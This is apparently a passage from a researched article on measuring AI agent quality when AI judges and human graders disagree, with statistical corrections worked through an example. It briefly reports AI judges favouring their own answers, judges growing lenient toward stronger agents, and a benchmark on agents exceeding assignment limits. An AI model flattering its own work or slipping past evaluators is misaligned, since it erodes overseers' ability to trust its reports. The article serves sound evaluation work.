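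Chae and colleagues found even less self-preference when judges graded the story selections without a note about authorship. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the researchers found no significant self-preference when they analysed all ten judges and let the effect vary between them.

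The results from Ansari and colleagues suggest the opposite. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it. All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. Because every judge ranked the same text, a model could not produce this gap just by writing better answers. The gap was smaller in the consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

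Models may favour familiar wording, formatting and reasoning, which would reconcile the studies. It would also explain why the preference nearly disappeared in the story selections, which contained no writing by the models. Ansari and colleagues' judges showed the preference without knowing who had written an answer, and giving them the names reduced the gap by only 0.09 places.

Beliefs shared by the writer and the judge may also play a part. A model that is mistaken about a drug may include the mistake in an answer and later accept it when acting as a judge. A physician would call this an error, whatever its cause, but the study can't show how often it happened. Its physicians had not finished their review, so it compared the judges only with other AI judges, which can also be wrong.

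A judge's apparent bias towards its own work also depends on whether scores or rankings are compared. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. This can happen when a judge marks everything strictly but still favours its own work over a competitor's. DeShong and colleagues found that none of their five judges met the criterion for favouring its own model family, but the study compared only two small models, and failing to detect bias is weak evidence that there is none.

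The usual remedy is a judge from a different model family. Using a different model from the same family may not be enough. Ansari and colleagues found a gap of 1.27 places when they compared judges by family, although this figure includes judges grading their own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites studies that found family preference after adjusting for quality or while using rubrics. A company comparing agents from several families can leave out each judge's grades for models in its own family. The remaining judges may have different biases, so the company still needs some human grades.

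A judge can also bias the evaluation of work it didn't write if it helped select that work. Suppose the agent writes several drafts, the company keeps one that the AI judge passes, and the same judge then grades it. If the judge's verdicts are consistent, every selected report passes, although about 26% of them (20 out of 77) are bad. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) studied systems in which judges choose among several models' answers. When independent judges evaluated the results, the win rates were 53–67% lower. The ranking of the systems stayed much the same, so the original judges had identified the better designs but overstated their advantage.

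### A different model behind the same name

A judge's name may stay the same while the model behind it changes. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) list the exact models behind the names they showed to participants. "GPT-4", for instance, was gpt-4-0125-preview, a version the short name alone would not identify.

Suppose the provider replaces the company's judge with a version that passes 25% of bad reports instead of 50%. The pass rate falls from 77% to 67%. The judge has improved, but a manager who does not know about the change will think the agent has become worse.

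Retraining a model in the same way can noticeably change which mistakes it makes as a judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, trained two Qwen judges that differed only in the random seed, the number that starts the random choices made during training. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, where 1 would mean identical mistakes. Both were small open models, so the figure may not apply to commercial judges.

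The company should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, record it with each grade, and regularly regrade a fixed set of reports. Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so using a dated version only delays the problem. Regrading a small set also misses small changes. If the set has 40 bad reports and the false-pass rate falls from 50% to 40%, only four fewer bad reports pass.

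### Anthropic's ratings of its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had made the ratings.

Readers can learn from this disclosure that the evaluator was an AI, and that the same developer made both the evaluator and the AI under evaluation and was also the evaluating organisation. They have good reason to ask about self-preference, but they cannot infer its size or even its direction, since GPT-4 was less favourable to its own inferior summaries than to those of other models.

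The February figure does provide one useful limit. Let $s$ be the true share of work that Claude leads, $t$ the share of that work that the rater recognises, and $f$ the share of other work that the rater wrongly credits to Claude. Then

$$\text{recorded share} = t\,s + f\,(1-s).$$

If the recorded share in February was under 1%, $f$ was at most about 1%. If the rater and the kind of work stayed the same, wrong credit can explain only about one of the 26 points in August, so a constant tendency to flatter Claude could not have produced the increase.

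But the rater or the work may have changed. A newer rating model could be more generous, or more of the August work could have been hard to classify. Knowing that Anthropic's models made the ratings is not enough to check either possibility. Readers would also need the model versions, the instructions, the material the raters saw, and a sample graded by independent people.

Anthropic (2026) had used a similar method in its January *Economic Index report*, in which Claude answered questions about anonymised conversations, including how successful Claude had been. If a user discovered a mistake after the conversation ended, the transcript would not show it, so the rater could not count it.

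### Why several judges can make the same mistake

A company may try to correct one judge's errors by adding others. Suppose it uses three judges, each of which passes 95% of good reports and 50% of bad ones, and sends out only reports that all three pass. If their errors are independent, all three will pass 85.7% of good reports (0.95³) and 12.5% of bad ones (0.5³). If they always make the same mistakes, the rates will stay at 95% and 50%, the same as with one judge.

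| Out of 60 good and 40 bad reports | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Good reports that all three pass | 51.4 | 57 |
| Bad reports that all three pass | 5 | 20 |
| Share of bad reports among those sent out | 8.9% | 26.0% |

In both cases, the record shows three passes for every report the company sends out, so the passes alone don't show whether 9% or 26% of those reports are bad.

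Real panels fall between these extremes. Researchers often describe them by an effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar{\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With independent errors, three judges count as three votes. With fully shared errors, they count as one.

Kohli measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and their answers were compared with the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases.

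Newer models make fewer errors, but more of those errors may be shared between models. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each model judged 91–93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The next table compares several panels, including one from *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on automatic labelling for online shops.

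| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, six leading and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Common training data and methods may explain part of the overlap, although these experiments do not identify the cause. Using judges from several developers only partly solves the problem. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found almost no difference, and the three most similar pairs of judges came from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

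More effective votes do not always produce a better decision. On the 400 pairs, a majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the panel of 11 that included weaker models. On a set of safety questions, the panel of 11 did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for the three models. In *SynthAVE*, the panel outperformed every individual judge. In Kohli's study, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little to make up for the judges' shared errors.

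Shared errors also affect statistical tests. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 answer pairs from one part of RewardBench, with ten judges voting on each pair. When they counted all 1,000 votes as independent, the difference between the better and worse answers was statistically significant in 79% of samples. When they counted each pair once, it was significant in 52%. For mathematics, the two ways of counting disagreed in at most 2% of samples.

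Adding judges would not help with the quarterly report if none of them had the conversion policy. The company can use reports that the accountant has also graded to measure how much its judges' errors overlap.

### Fatigue, interpretation and expertise in human grading

People can lack information too, but they also get tired. Suppose the accountant grades 50 reports in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, with 20 bad reports in each half. If her only errors are passing five bad reports in the afternoon, her pass rate rises from 60% in the morning to 70% in the afternoon, and her rate for the day is 65% instead of 60%.

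Shorter sessions and a random order make such a change less likely and easier to detect. A random order also keeps the company from confusing fatigue with a change in the reports. But a ten-point difference between two groups of 50 could easily be due to chance, so the company would need to look at several sessions or have her regrade some afternoon reports on another morning.

Evaluators can also read the same rubric differently. The quarterly report's rubric requires an explanation of large changes, but one accountant may count a 5% change as large while another may only count changes of 20% or more. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) show where such disagreements tend to occur. Their benchmark tests whether AI models behave honestly and safely under pressure. To check its AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, they had people grade 50 conversations from 1 to 5, with five people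 grading each one.

The typical spread between the human scores was 0.33 points for failures, 0.67 for passes and 1.01 for borderline cases. More precise criteria and worked examples can help evaluators agree on borderline cases, but they also change which work passes. If the company defines a large change as 10%, the accountants will agree more often, but a misleading 9% change will go unexplained.

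Limited expertise produces errors that discussion may not fix, because evaluators who have never read the conversion policy cannot remind one another of it. Human panels also contain less independent information than their size suggests. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. That is better than the AI panel, but the comparison favours people because the same group's majority answer counted as correct, so a mistake that most of them shared would not count as an error.

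A company should therefore choose evaluators with different relevant knowledge before it adds more people with the same background.

### Expectations

An evaluator may judge an agent partly by what others have said about it. Morabito and colleagues asked 162 people to each work with one of six AI models on an image, a job application message and humorous acronyms. Before they started, participants saw a page that either described their model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker model from the same family.

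Participants who expected a stronger model initially rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed after they used the model, but did not close. The model's description made no difference to the quality of their work. Changes in their impressions were not clearly related to that quality either, and depended more on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it.

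The participants gave a general opinion of a model, while our accountant applies a rubric to one report, which should leave less room for expectations to affect the judgement. GPT-5 scored the quality of the work in this study and was also one of the six models that participants used. Self-preference could have raised the scores for GPT-5's work, but it would not easily explain why the description made no difference among people who used the same model. Human raters checked a sample of the scores.

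The company can reduce the effect by hiding the agent's name and version from the accountant. She may still recognise a new version from its style or layout, especially if colleagues have told her what to expect.

### The same verdict for different reasons

An AI judge and a person can agree on a grade even though they noticed different things. Petrova and Burden compared the reasons as well as the scores. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the average human scores and were within one point of them in 84% of the conversations.

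The judge and the human raters also marked which criteria the model had met and which faults it had shown. The researchers compared these choices using F1, where 1 is a perfect match, and found scores of 0.69 for the criteria met and 0.11 for the faults. When a conversation went wrong, the judge and most of the human raters usually pointed to different faults.

The low figure needs some caution, because only eight of the 50 conversations were clear failures by the judge's scores. Petrova and Burden also suggest that ambiguous criteria or the design of the grading form may have contributed to it.

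The difference matters when a company acts on the grades. Suppose the judge fails a quarterly report because the commentary is too short, while the accountant fails it because the exchange rate is wrong. The record shows the same grade from both. If the developers follow the judge's explanation, they will make the agent write more. The next report will have the same wrong rate, but the judge will pass it. The judge and the accountant may therefore agree about one version of an agent and disagree about the next.

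Recording a specific fault from a fixed list makes such cases visible, but it takes more of the accountant's time. An AI judge's stated reason also may not be what determined its verdict. To test this, the company can correct only the fault the judge named and have the judge grade the report again.

### Code checks that test the wrong thing

A code check repeats any mistake its programmer made, though it does not get tired or prefer its own writing. In each of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, an AI model has to repair real code and a program tests the repair. Human reviewers had selected these problems to improve on an earlier version of the set. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem,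 and another team checked any fault they reported.

The engineers found serious faults in the tests or the descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected working repairs that differed in some detail from the expected one. One test tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a repair without a function of that name failed before the program could test whether it worked.

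Another 18.8% had tests that were too wide because they checked for things the description had not requested. In OpenAI's example, a mathematical function had three separate bugs. The description mentioned one, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed that bug correctly and still failed.

These percentages do not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. About 82 of the audited problems were faulty, which is 16% of all 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest of the set. Choosing problems this way works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but it is much less likely to find tests that accept bad work, because a model would tend to pass those.

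The company could make both kinds of mistake when it adds a check for the exchange rate. If the program requires four decimal places, it may fail a correct report that shows two. If it checks only the rate printed in the commentary, it may pass a report whose spreadsheet uses a different one. Someone should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures.

Expert review finds many of these faults, but it is labour-intensive. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems takes at least 828 individual reviews. A newer test set that replaces a faulty one still needs this review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of another widely used set, SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

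## How to combine human and AI judgements in one result

The company can't remove every cause of its judge's errors, but it can measure the errors and correct the total for them. Suppose the agent has now written 1,000 reports. The judge grades all of them, and the accountant, who has time for only 100, grades a random sample. These 100 reports are the double-graded sample. As before, the accountant passes 60 of them and the judge passes 77. The judge passes 693 of the other 900, which is again 77%.

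### Why averaging all the grades gives the wrong answer

The obvious method, using the accountant's grade where there is one and the judge's grade everywhere else, can overstate the share of good reports. When she grades a tenth of the reports, it gives 75.3%, as in the earlier example of a changing mix of evaluators, although only about 60% are good.

Adding more AI grades narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the judge's errors. The usual 95% confidence interval for the judge's figure of 77% on 900 reports runs from about 74% to 80%, and the true figure is far outside it.

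Subtracting a fixed 17 points from the judge's pass rate isn't a general solution either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the direction of the error depends on the quality of the work. The company's judge overstates the pass rate when fewer than about 91% of the reports are good. It passes 86% of reports when 80% are good, but only about 93% when 95% are good, because it still fails one good report in 20 and there are few bad reports for it to pass by mistake.

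### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Doctors have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, called the share of positive tests "a bad estimate" and gave a correction. A pass from the judge corresponds to a positive test.

Let $\theta$ be the share of reports that are good, $s_1$ the share of good reports that the judge passes and $s_0$ the share of bad reports that it fails. The judge's pass rate $p$ consists of correct passes and wrong ones:

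$$p = s_1\theta + (1-s_0)(1-\theta) = (s_1+s_0-1)\,\theta + (1-s_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the corrected rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p+s_0-1}{s_1+s_0-1} = \frac{0.77+0.50-1}{0.95+0.50-1} = \frac{0.27}{0.45} = 0.60.$$

The denominator, Youden's index, is the difference between the judge's pass rates for good and bad work, which for this judge is 95% minus 50%, or 0.45. If the agent turned 100 bad reports into good ones, the judge would pass only 45 more, since it was already passing half of them. Dividing by 0.45 corrects for this, but it also enlarges any error in the inputs. If chance moves the judge's pass rate by one percentage point, the corrected rate moves by 2.2 points.

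The problem becomes severe when $s_1+s_0$ is close to 1. The GPT-4.1 mini judge in Im's study passed about 97% of good work and 92% of bad work, so its index was 0.05. An error of one point in its pass rate would change the corrected figure by 20 points. If the index is zero, the judge passes good and bad work equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about quality. The formula can also give impossible results, such as −4% if the company's judge passes only 48% of the work by chance.

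The company's values for $s_1$ and $s_0$ are uncertain because they are estimated from the double-graded sample, as 57 out of 60 and 20 out of 40. Lee and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this uncertainty. In the running example, it gives a standard error of about 8.6 points. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance in sampling. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

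The accountant passed 60 of the 100 random reports she graded, so her grades alone also give 60%, with a standard error of only 4.9 points. The correction is less precise because it uses her grades only to estimate the judge's error rates.

Lee and colleagues worked out when corrected AI grades would be more precise than human grades alone, assuming an unlimited supply of AI grades. An AI judge that is equally accurate on good and bad work must be right at least 85% of the time to meet their condition. They estimated the error rates of seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of answer comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, their confidence intervals contained the true value in 95–99% of trials but were 18 to 27 points wide.

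### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a correction that works for many kinds of prediction, from proteomics to census data. For the company, it takes the judge's pass rate on the AI-only reports and adds the average difference between the human and AI grades on the double-graded sample:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{693}{900}}_{\text{judge, AI-only}} + \underbrace{\frac{3-20}{100}}_{\text{human minus judge}} = 0.77-0.17 = 0.60.$$

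A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The three reports that only the accountant passed each add 1 to the difference, the 20 that only the judge passed each subtract 1, and the 77 on which they agreed add nothing. The method works without an explanation of why the judge errs, but the double-graded reports must be a random sample so that their average difference is a fair estimate of the average difference in the other reports.

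The standard error has one part for each group of reports:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77\times0.23}{900}+\frac{0.23-0.17^2}{100}} \approx 0.047.$$

The second part comes from the 100 double-graded reports and accounts for about 90% of the variance. The judge and the accountant disagree so often that the correction is uncertain. The combined estimate has a standard error of 4.7 points, only slightly lower than the 4.9 from the accountant's grades alone.

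In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two corrections and proved that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples. Their proof assumes that the items people grade are chosen purely at random.

The company can do a little better by giving the judge less weight. *PPI++* (2023) introduces a weight $\lambda$ for this purpose:

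$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \text{human mean} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's mean on AI-only} - \text{judge's mean on double-graded}).$$

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses only the human grades. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the judge is biased. By the formula from Chen and colleagues, the best weight for the running example is about 0.55, which reduces the standard error to 4.3 points.

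The weight matters more when the judge is very poor. If the company's judge had error rates like those of Im's GPT-4.1 mini judge, and 60% of the reports were still good, the original method would have a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the human grades alone, so the company would do better to ignore the judge. In large samples, a well-chosen weight prevents the combined result from being less precise than the human grades alone.

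The next table compares the methods for the company's judge and for a better one that judges 95% of good reports and 95% of bad reports correctly. All standard errors are calculated from the published formulas.

| Method | Estimate with the company's judge | Standard error | Standard error with the better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's 900 grades, uncorrected | 77% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Accountant's 100 grades alone | 60% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
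| Correction for error rates | 60% | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| The same with the best weight | 60% | 4.3 | 2.6 |

The uncorrected figure has the smallest standard error in both columns, because a standard error does not include bias.

These formulas are less reliable when there are very few human grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that prediction-powered inference can then do worse than human grades alone. The paper's software does not report corrected results from fewer than 15 human-labelled items. Even with 15 random reports, the accountant would see only about six bad ones, too few to estimate the judge's false-pass rate well.

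### How many human grades the AI grades are worth

The 900 AI grades improve the company's estimate about as much as 33 extra human grades would. An accountant who graded 133 random reports without using the AI grades would also get a standard error of 4.3 points.

More AI grades would add very little. Even an unlimited number cannot multiply the effective number of human grades by more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

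where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the accountant's. In the running example $\rho$ is about 0.52, so the limit is about 1.4. A hundred human grades and a million AI grades are worth about 138 human grades. For the better judge the limit is about 5.1, or 509 human grades.

The company's judge is still useful. If a report takes an hour to grade, 33 human grades take most of a working week, while 900 AI grades may cost less than $50. But a company that wants a much more precise result would do better to spend its money on human grades or a better judge. With the original method, grading another 100 reports by hand reduces the standard error from 4.7 to 3.5 points, and replacing the judge with the better one reduces it to 2.8. Extra grades from the present judge can't reduce it below 4.5, however many the company buys.

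The saving is usually smaller still when the company compares two versions of its agent. The versions tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, and only the tasks where their results differ help show which is better. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) studied such comparisons on 250 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's tests as the reference. With reference labels for 80 problems, adding the AI judge's grades with a tuned weight narrowed the confidence interval for the difference between the versions from 14.9 to 14.2 points. On web tasks labelled by experts, the interval narrowed from 15.8 to 13.8 points.

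### When people check only the judge's failures

A company with little human time might ask the accountant to check only the reports that the judge failed, in case some of them are good. In the original 100 reports, she would check 23 and restore three, which would raise the recorded passes from 77 to 80. All her decisions are correct, but the recorded pass rate has moved further from the true 60%, because nobody checked the 20 bad reports that the judge passed.

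This record could easily mislead a reader. It contains human grades for nearly a quarter of the work, and everything the judge failed has been checked a second time. The company could accurately describe the result as "AI grading with human review", even though 20 of the 80 passes would still be wrong.

Neither correction gives a valid result if the company treats these 23 reports as its double-graded sample. Prediction-powered inference would add the average difference of 3/23, or 13 percentage points, to the judge's 77% and give 90%. The correction for error rates would give no estimate, because the judge failed all three good reports and all 20 bad ones, so $s_1$ is 0, $s_0$ is 1 and the denominator is zero.

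It would work better here for the accountant to check only the reports that the judge passed. The accountant would check 77 reports and reject 20, leaving 57 passes and an error of three points. But this takes more than three times as much work, and it is a good choice only because this judge rarely fails good reports.

### Random samples and weights

The accountant can still grade a larger share of the failures than of the passes if the company records how it chose the reports. The judge passed 770 of the 1,000 reports and failed 230. Suppose she grades a random tenth of the passes and a random fifth of the failures. She finds 57 good reports among the 77 passes and six among the 46 failures.

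Her own pass rate is 63 out of 123, or 51%, which is too low because the draw favoured reports the judge had failed. To correct this, the company weights each report by the inverse of its chance of selection. A report from the passes stands for ten reports and one from the failures stands for five:

$$\frac{57\times10 + 6\times5}{1000} = \frac{600}{1000} = 0.60.$$

The method works for any pattern of selection as long as every report had some chance of reaching the accountant and the company knows that chance. It doesn't work if the accountant reviews only the reports that the judge failed, because the reports that passed had no chance of selection. The company should store the chance of selection with each human grade. Without it, somebody who later finds the 123 human grades in the record will probably calculate 51%.

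*ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, shows how much weighting a sample can change the measured accuracy of an AI judge. An expert labelled 100 attempts by agents, half of which the judge had flagged for a violation. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged violations and found none in the other 50 attempts. The judge had therefore cleared 50 of the 64 attempts without a violation, or 78%. The judge had flagged a much smaller share of the population the sample came from, and weighting the attempts to match that population raised the figure to 90.5%.

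The expert checked a sample of 50 attempts that the judge had cleared and found no violations. This result is consistent with violations in up to about 6% of all the attempts that the judge cleared.

Precision also depends on which reports are sampled more heavily. If the accountant grades 50 passes and 50 failures, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 5.0 points, no better than her grades on 100 random reports without the judge. If she grades 77 passes and 23 failures, in proportion to their numbers, the standard error falls to about 4.3 points. She agrees with 20 of the judge's 23 failures, so the company would learn little from checking more of them. Most of the uncertainty is in the passes, about a quarter of which are bad. Li tried to improve comparisons between agents by having people review more of the tasks where the judge's verdicts on the two versions differed. On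 the software problems, the resulting interval was no narrower than one from reference labels alone.

### Choosing which work to send to a person

Random samples are good for estimating a pass rate, but a company also wants to stop individual bad reports from going out. To do that, it makes sense to send the accountant the reports where she is most likely to change the outcome, an approach researchers call routing.

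*Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites two earlier approaches. In "learning to defer", a model learns from past cases which ones to hand over to an expert. In Cascaded Selective Evaluation, by Jung and colleagues, a judge grades an item only if its confidence is high enough to meet a target for agreement with people, and otherwise passes the item up to another evaluator. The 2026 paper covers which AI judges to call on a limited budget. It points out that a router must choose the next evaluator using only information available before that evaluator grades the item, and that another judge may add nothing to the verdicts already collected, which is the problem of shared errors again.

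*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in an online shop. It sorts products into those a model can label directly, those likely to benefit from step-by-step reasoning, and those for which both automated methods are unreliable. People label the last group within a fixed budget, and the team uses their labels to improve the prompts and rules. The system treats the human label as correct, although the paper acknowledges that people can apply subjective rules inconsistently.

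Routing can improve individual decisions and still leave the pass rate wrong. Suppose the accountant gets more time and grades the 300 reports for which the judge gave the lowest confidence. These happen to include all 30 of the good reports that the judge failed and 100 of the 200 bad ones that it passed. After her corrections, the record shows 770 + 30 − 100 = 700 passes. She has prevented 100 bad reports from going out, but the recorded pass rate is 70%, still ten points too high.

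To correct the rate, the company can also have her review a random tenth of the other 700 reports. She should find about ten more wrong passes, each representing ten reports, so the estimate falls from 70% to 60%. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already combined both kinds of review. The random sample is the only part of the review that can show how many errors the router missed, though it may seem like a waste of an expert's time because most of those grades turn out to be right.

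The report with the wrong exchange rate would probably be among the missed ones. The judge has no access to the conversion policy, so nothing in the report would lower its confidence. A rule that sends every report with a currency conversion to the accountant would be more likely to catch the error. A company should not rely on confidence alone if it knows its judge lacks certain facts.

### Using an old correction for a new agent

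For each new version of the agent, whether the company has to pay for another 100 human grades depends on what has changed.

Suppose the new version writes good reports 80% of the time, and the judge's error rates for good and bad reports stay the same. The judge passes 86%. Subtracting the old difference of 17 points gives 69%, which leaves out more than half of the improvement. Correcting for the error rates gives (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45 = 80%, the true rate. Lee and colleagues recommend this correction because it remains valid when the share of good work changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't.

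*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the two corrections are connected. A company can carry the weighted form of prediction-powered inference over to a new agent only if the weight is 1 divided by Youden's index. In the example, the weight is 1 / 0.45, so the company multiplies every change in the judge's pass rate by about 2.2. The estimate is then 0.60 + (0.86 − 0.77) / 0.45 = 0.80, the same as from the correction for error rates.

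This multiplication can enlarge a false improvement if the judge's error rates also change. Suppose the new version is no better than the old one, but its bad reports are more convincing, so the judge passes 60% of them instead of 50%. The judge's raw pass rate rises from 77% to 81%, a false improvement of four points. With the old correction, the new version's result is (0.81 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45 = 69%, and the false improvement grows to nine points.

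Li found that correcting a new agent version's pass rate with the judge's error rates on the old version made the estimated difference between the two versions less accurate in 59 of 60 comparisons on software problems. The study covered 35 published agents, which used the same simple framework with different models and settings, and 20 pairs of successive versions. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) decided whether each repair worked. The estimated difference was wrong by an average of 3.8 points with the judges' uncorrected grades and 19.5 points after the correction.

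Part of the added error comes from dividing uncertain numbers by a small index, typically between 0.19 and 0.38 for these judges. Li simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, and for them the old correction increased the average error by a factor of about 1.7. For the real judges the factor was 5.2, so noise alone does not explain the increase. The real judges were more likely to accept a failed repair from a stronger agent than from a weaker one on the same problem. If a company keeps improving its agent, an unchanged judge may therefore become more lenient.

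The size of the effect depends on the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 graded most of the same repairs before an outage stopped the work, and the old correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. On web tasks from AgentRewardBench, where human experts provided the reference labels, the error rose from 4.3 to 6.7 points. The software results also depend on tests in which OpenAI found many faults. Li had another AI model recheck a sample of the test results and found no sign that faulty tests explained the link with stronger agents. Independent engineers have not yet reviewed the repairs.

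One of Li's comparisons shows how an agent's habits can change a judge's error rate. In a test with simulated shop customers, GPT-4o scored nine points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the database check, but almost 18 points above it when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. The shop's policy forbids an agent to use a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o did so much less often, but the database check ignores it. The judge cited the rule in almost a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. It was arguably applying the policy more strictly than the database check did, but error rates measured on GPT-4o would not show how the judge treats Claude.

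Fiedler reports an even larger reversal on multiple-choice questions in biology. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points. Weighted prediction-powered inference, using separate human-checked samples for each model, put Gemma 14.9 points ahead. This estimate favored the right model but was too large, and its confidence interval did not include the true difference. The judge's index for Gemma's answers was only 0.09, meaning it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so no correction worked well.

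The mix of work can change as well as the agent. Suppose the judge passes 20% of bad domestic reports and 80% of bad foreign ones. If half of the bad reports are foreign, its false-pass rate is 50%. If the foreign share rises to 75% the next quarter, the rate rises to 65%, although the judge treats each type as before. The company can adjust for this by giving more weight to the foreign reports in its old sample, if it has enough of them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) distinguishes changes in the mix of work, in the share of work that is correct, and in how grades relate to similar work. Each needs a different adjustment, and the failure of one adjustment does not show which change has occurred.

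When a team uses an AI judge in a new field of work, measuring its reliability there is safer than adjusting measurements from another field. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) tested how well judges could tell whether answers were faithful to their source documents. The chosen judge, GPT-4o, is an older model, and its reliability varied between sets of 100 answers from different fields. The paper concludes that a team cannot certify a judge in one field and assume it will perform as well in others.

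Some researchers are trying to make corrections for AI judges' bias transfer to new models. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses earlier human comparisons to estimate how each judge's bias depends on features of the responses, then applies the estimate to a new model. If a judge favours long answers, for example, the method can adjust for that bias when a new model writes longer ones. It cannot easily adjust for a habit that no earlier model had, or that the chosen features do not capture.

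For an important decision, such as whether to replace the old agent, the company should have people grade a random sample of tasks that both versions have attempted. It can then use current work to estimate the difference between the versions, with the AI grades serving only to narrow the interval around that estimate. This requires up to twice as many human grades as testing the new version alone, but it does not depend on the AI judge's old error rates.

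### What to publish with a corrected result

Fiedler recommends that a report state whether the result is corrected, which method the organisation used, how many human labels it had, and whether they came from the same agent. The report should also give the judge's pass rate for good work and fail rate for bad work, with confidence intervals, and state which sources of uncertainty these intervals cover. When a report compares two agents, readers also need to know how much Youden's index differs between them.

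For the running example, the company could publish an estimate of 60% with a 95% interval of about 51% to 69%, based on prediction-powered inference with 900 reports graded only by the AI judge and 100 random reports that the accountant also graded. It should show the judge's uncorrected 77% next to this estimate and add that the judge gave failing grades to 20 of the 40 bad reports in the sample. With only 40 bad reports, the true share of bad reports that the judge fails could be from about 35% to 65%, which is a good reason not to reuse this correction for the next version of the agent.

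The corrected figure describes the 1,000 reports as a group and does not show which of the reports the judge passed are bad. Similarly, a correction to scores from 1 to 5 can reproduce the overall distribution of the reference scores and still assign the wrong scores to individual items (*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026). To know whether a particular report is safe to send, the company still needs somebody who knows the conversion policy to check it.

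## What happens when evaluators disagree or a grade is changed

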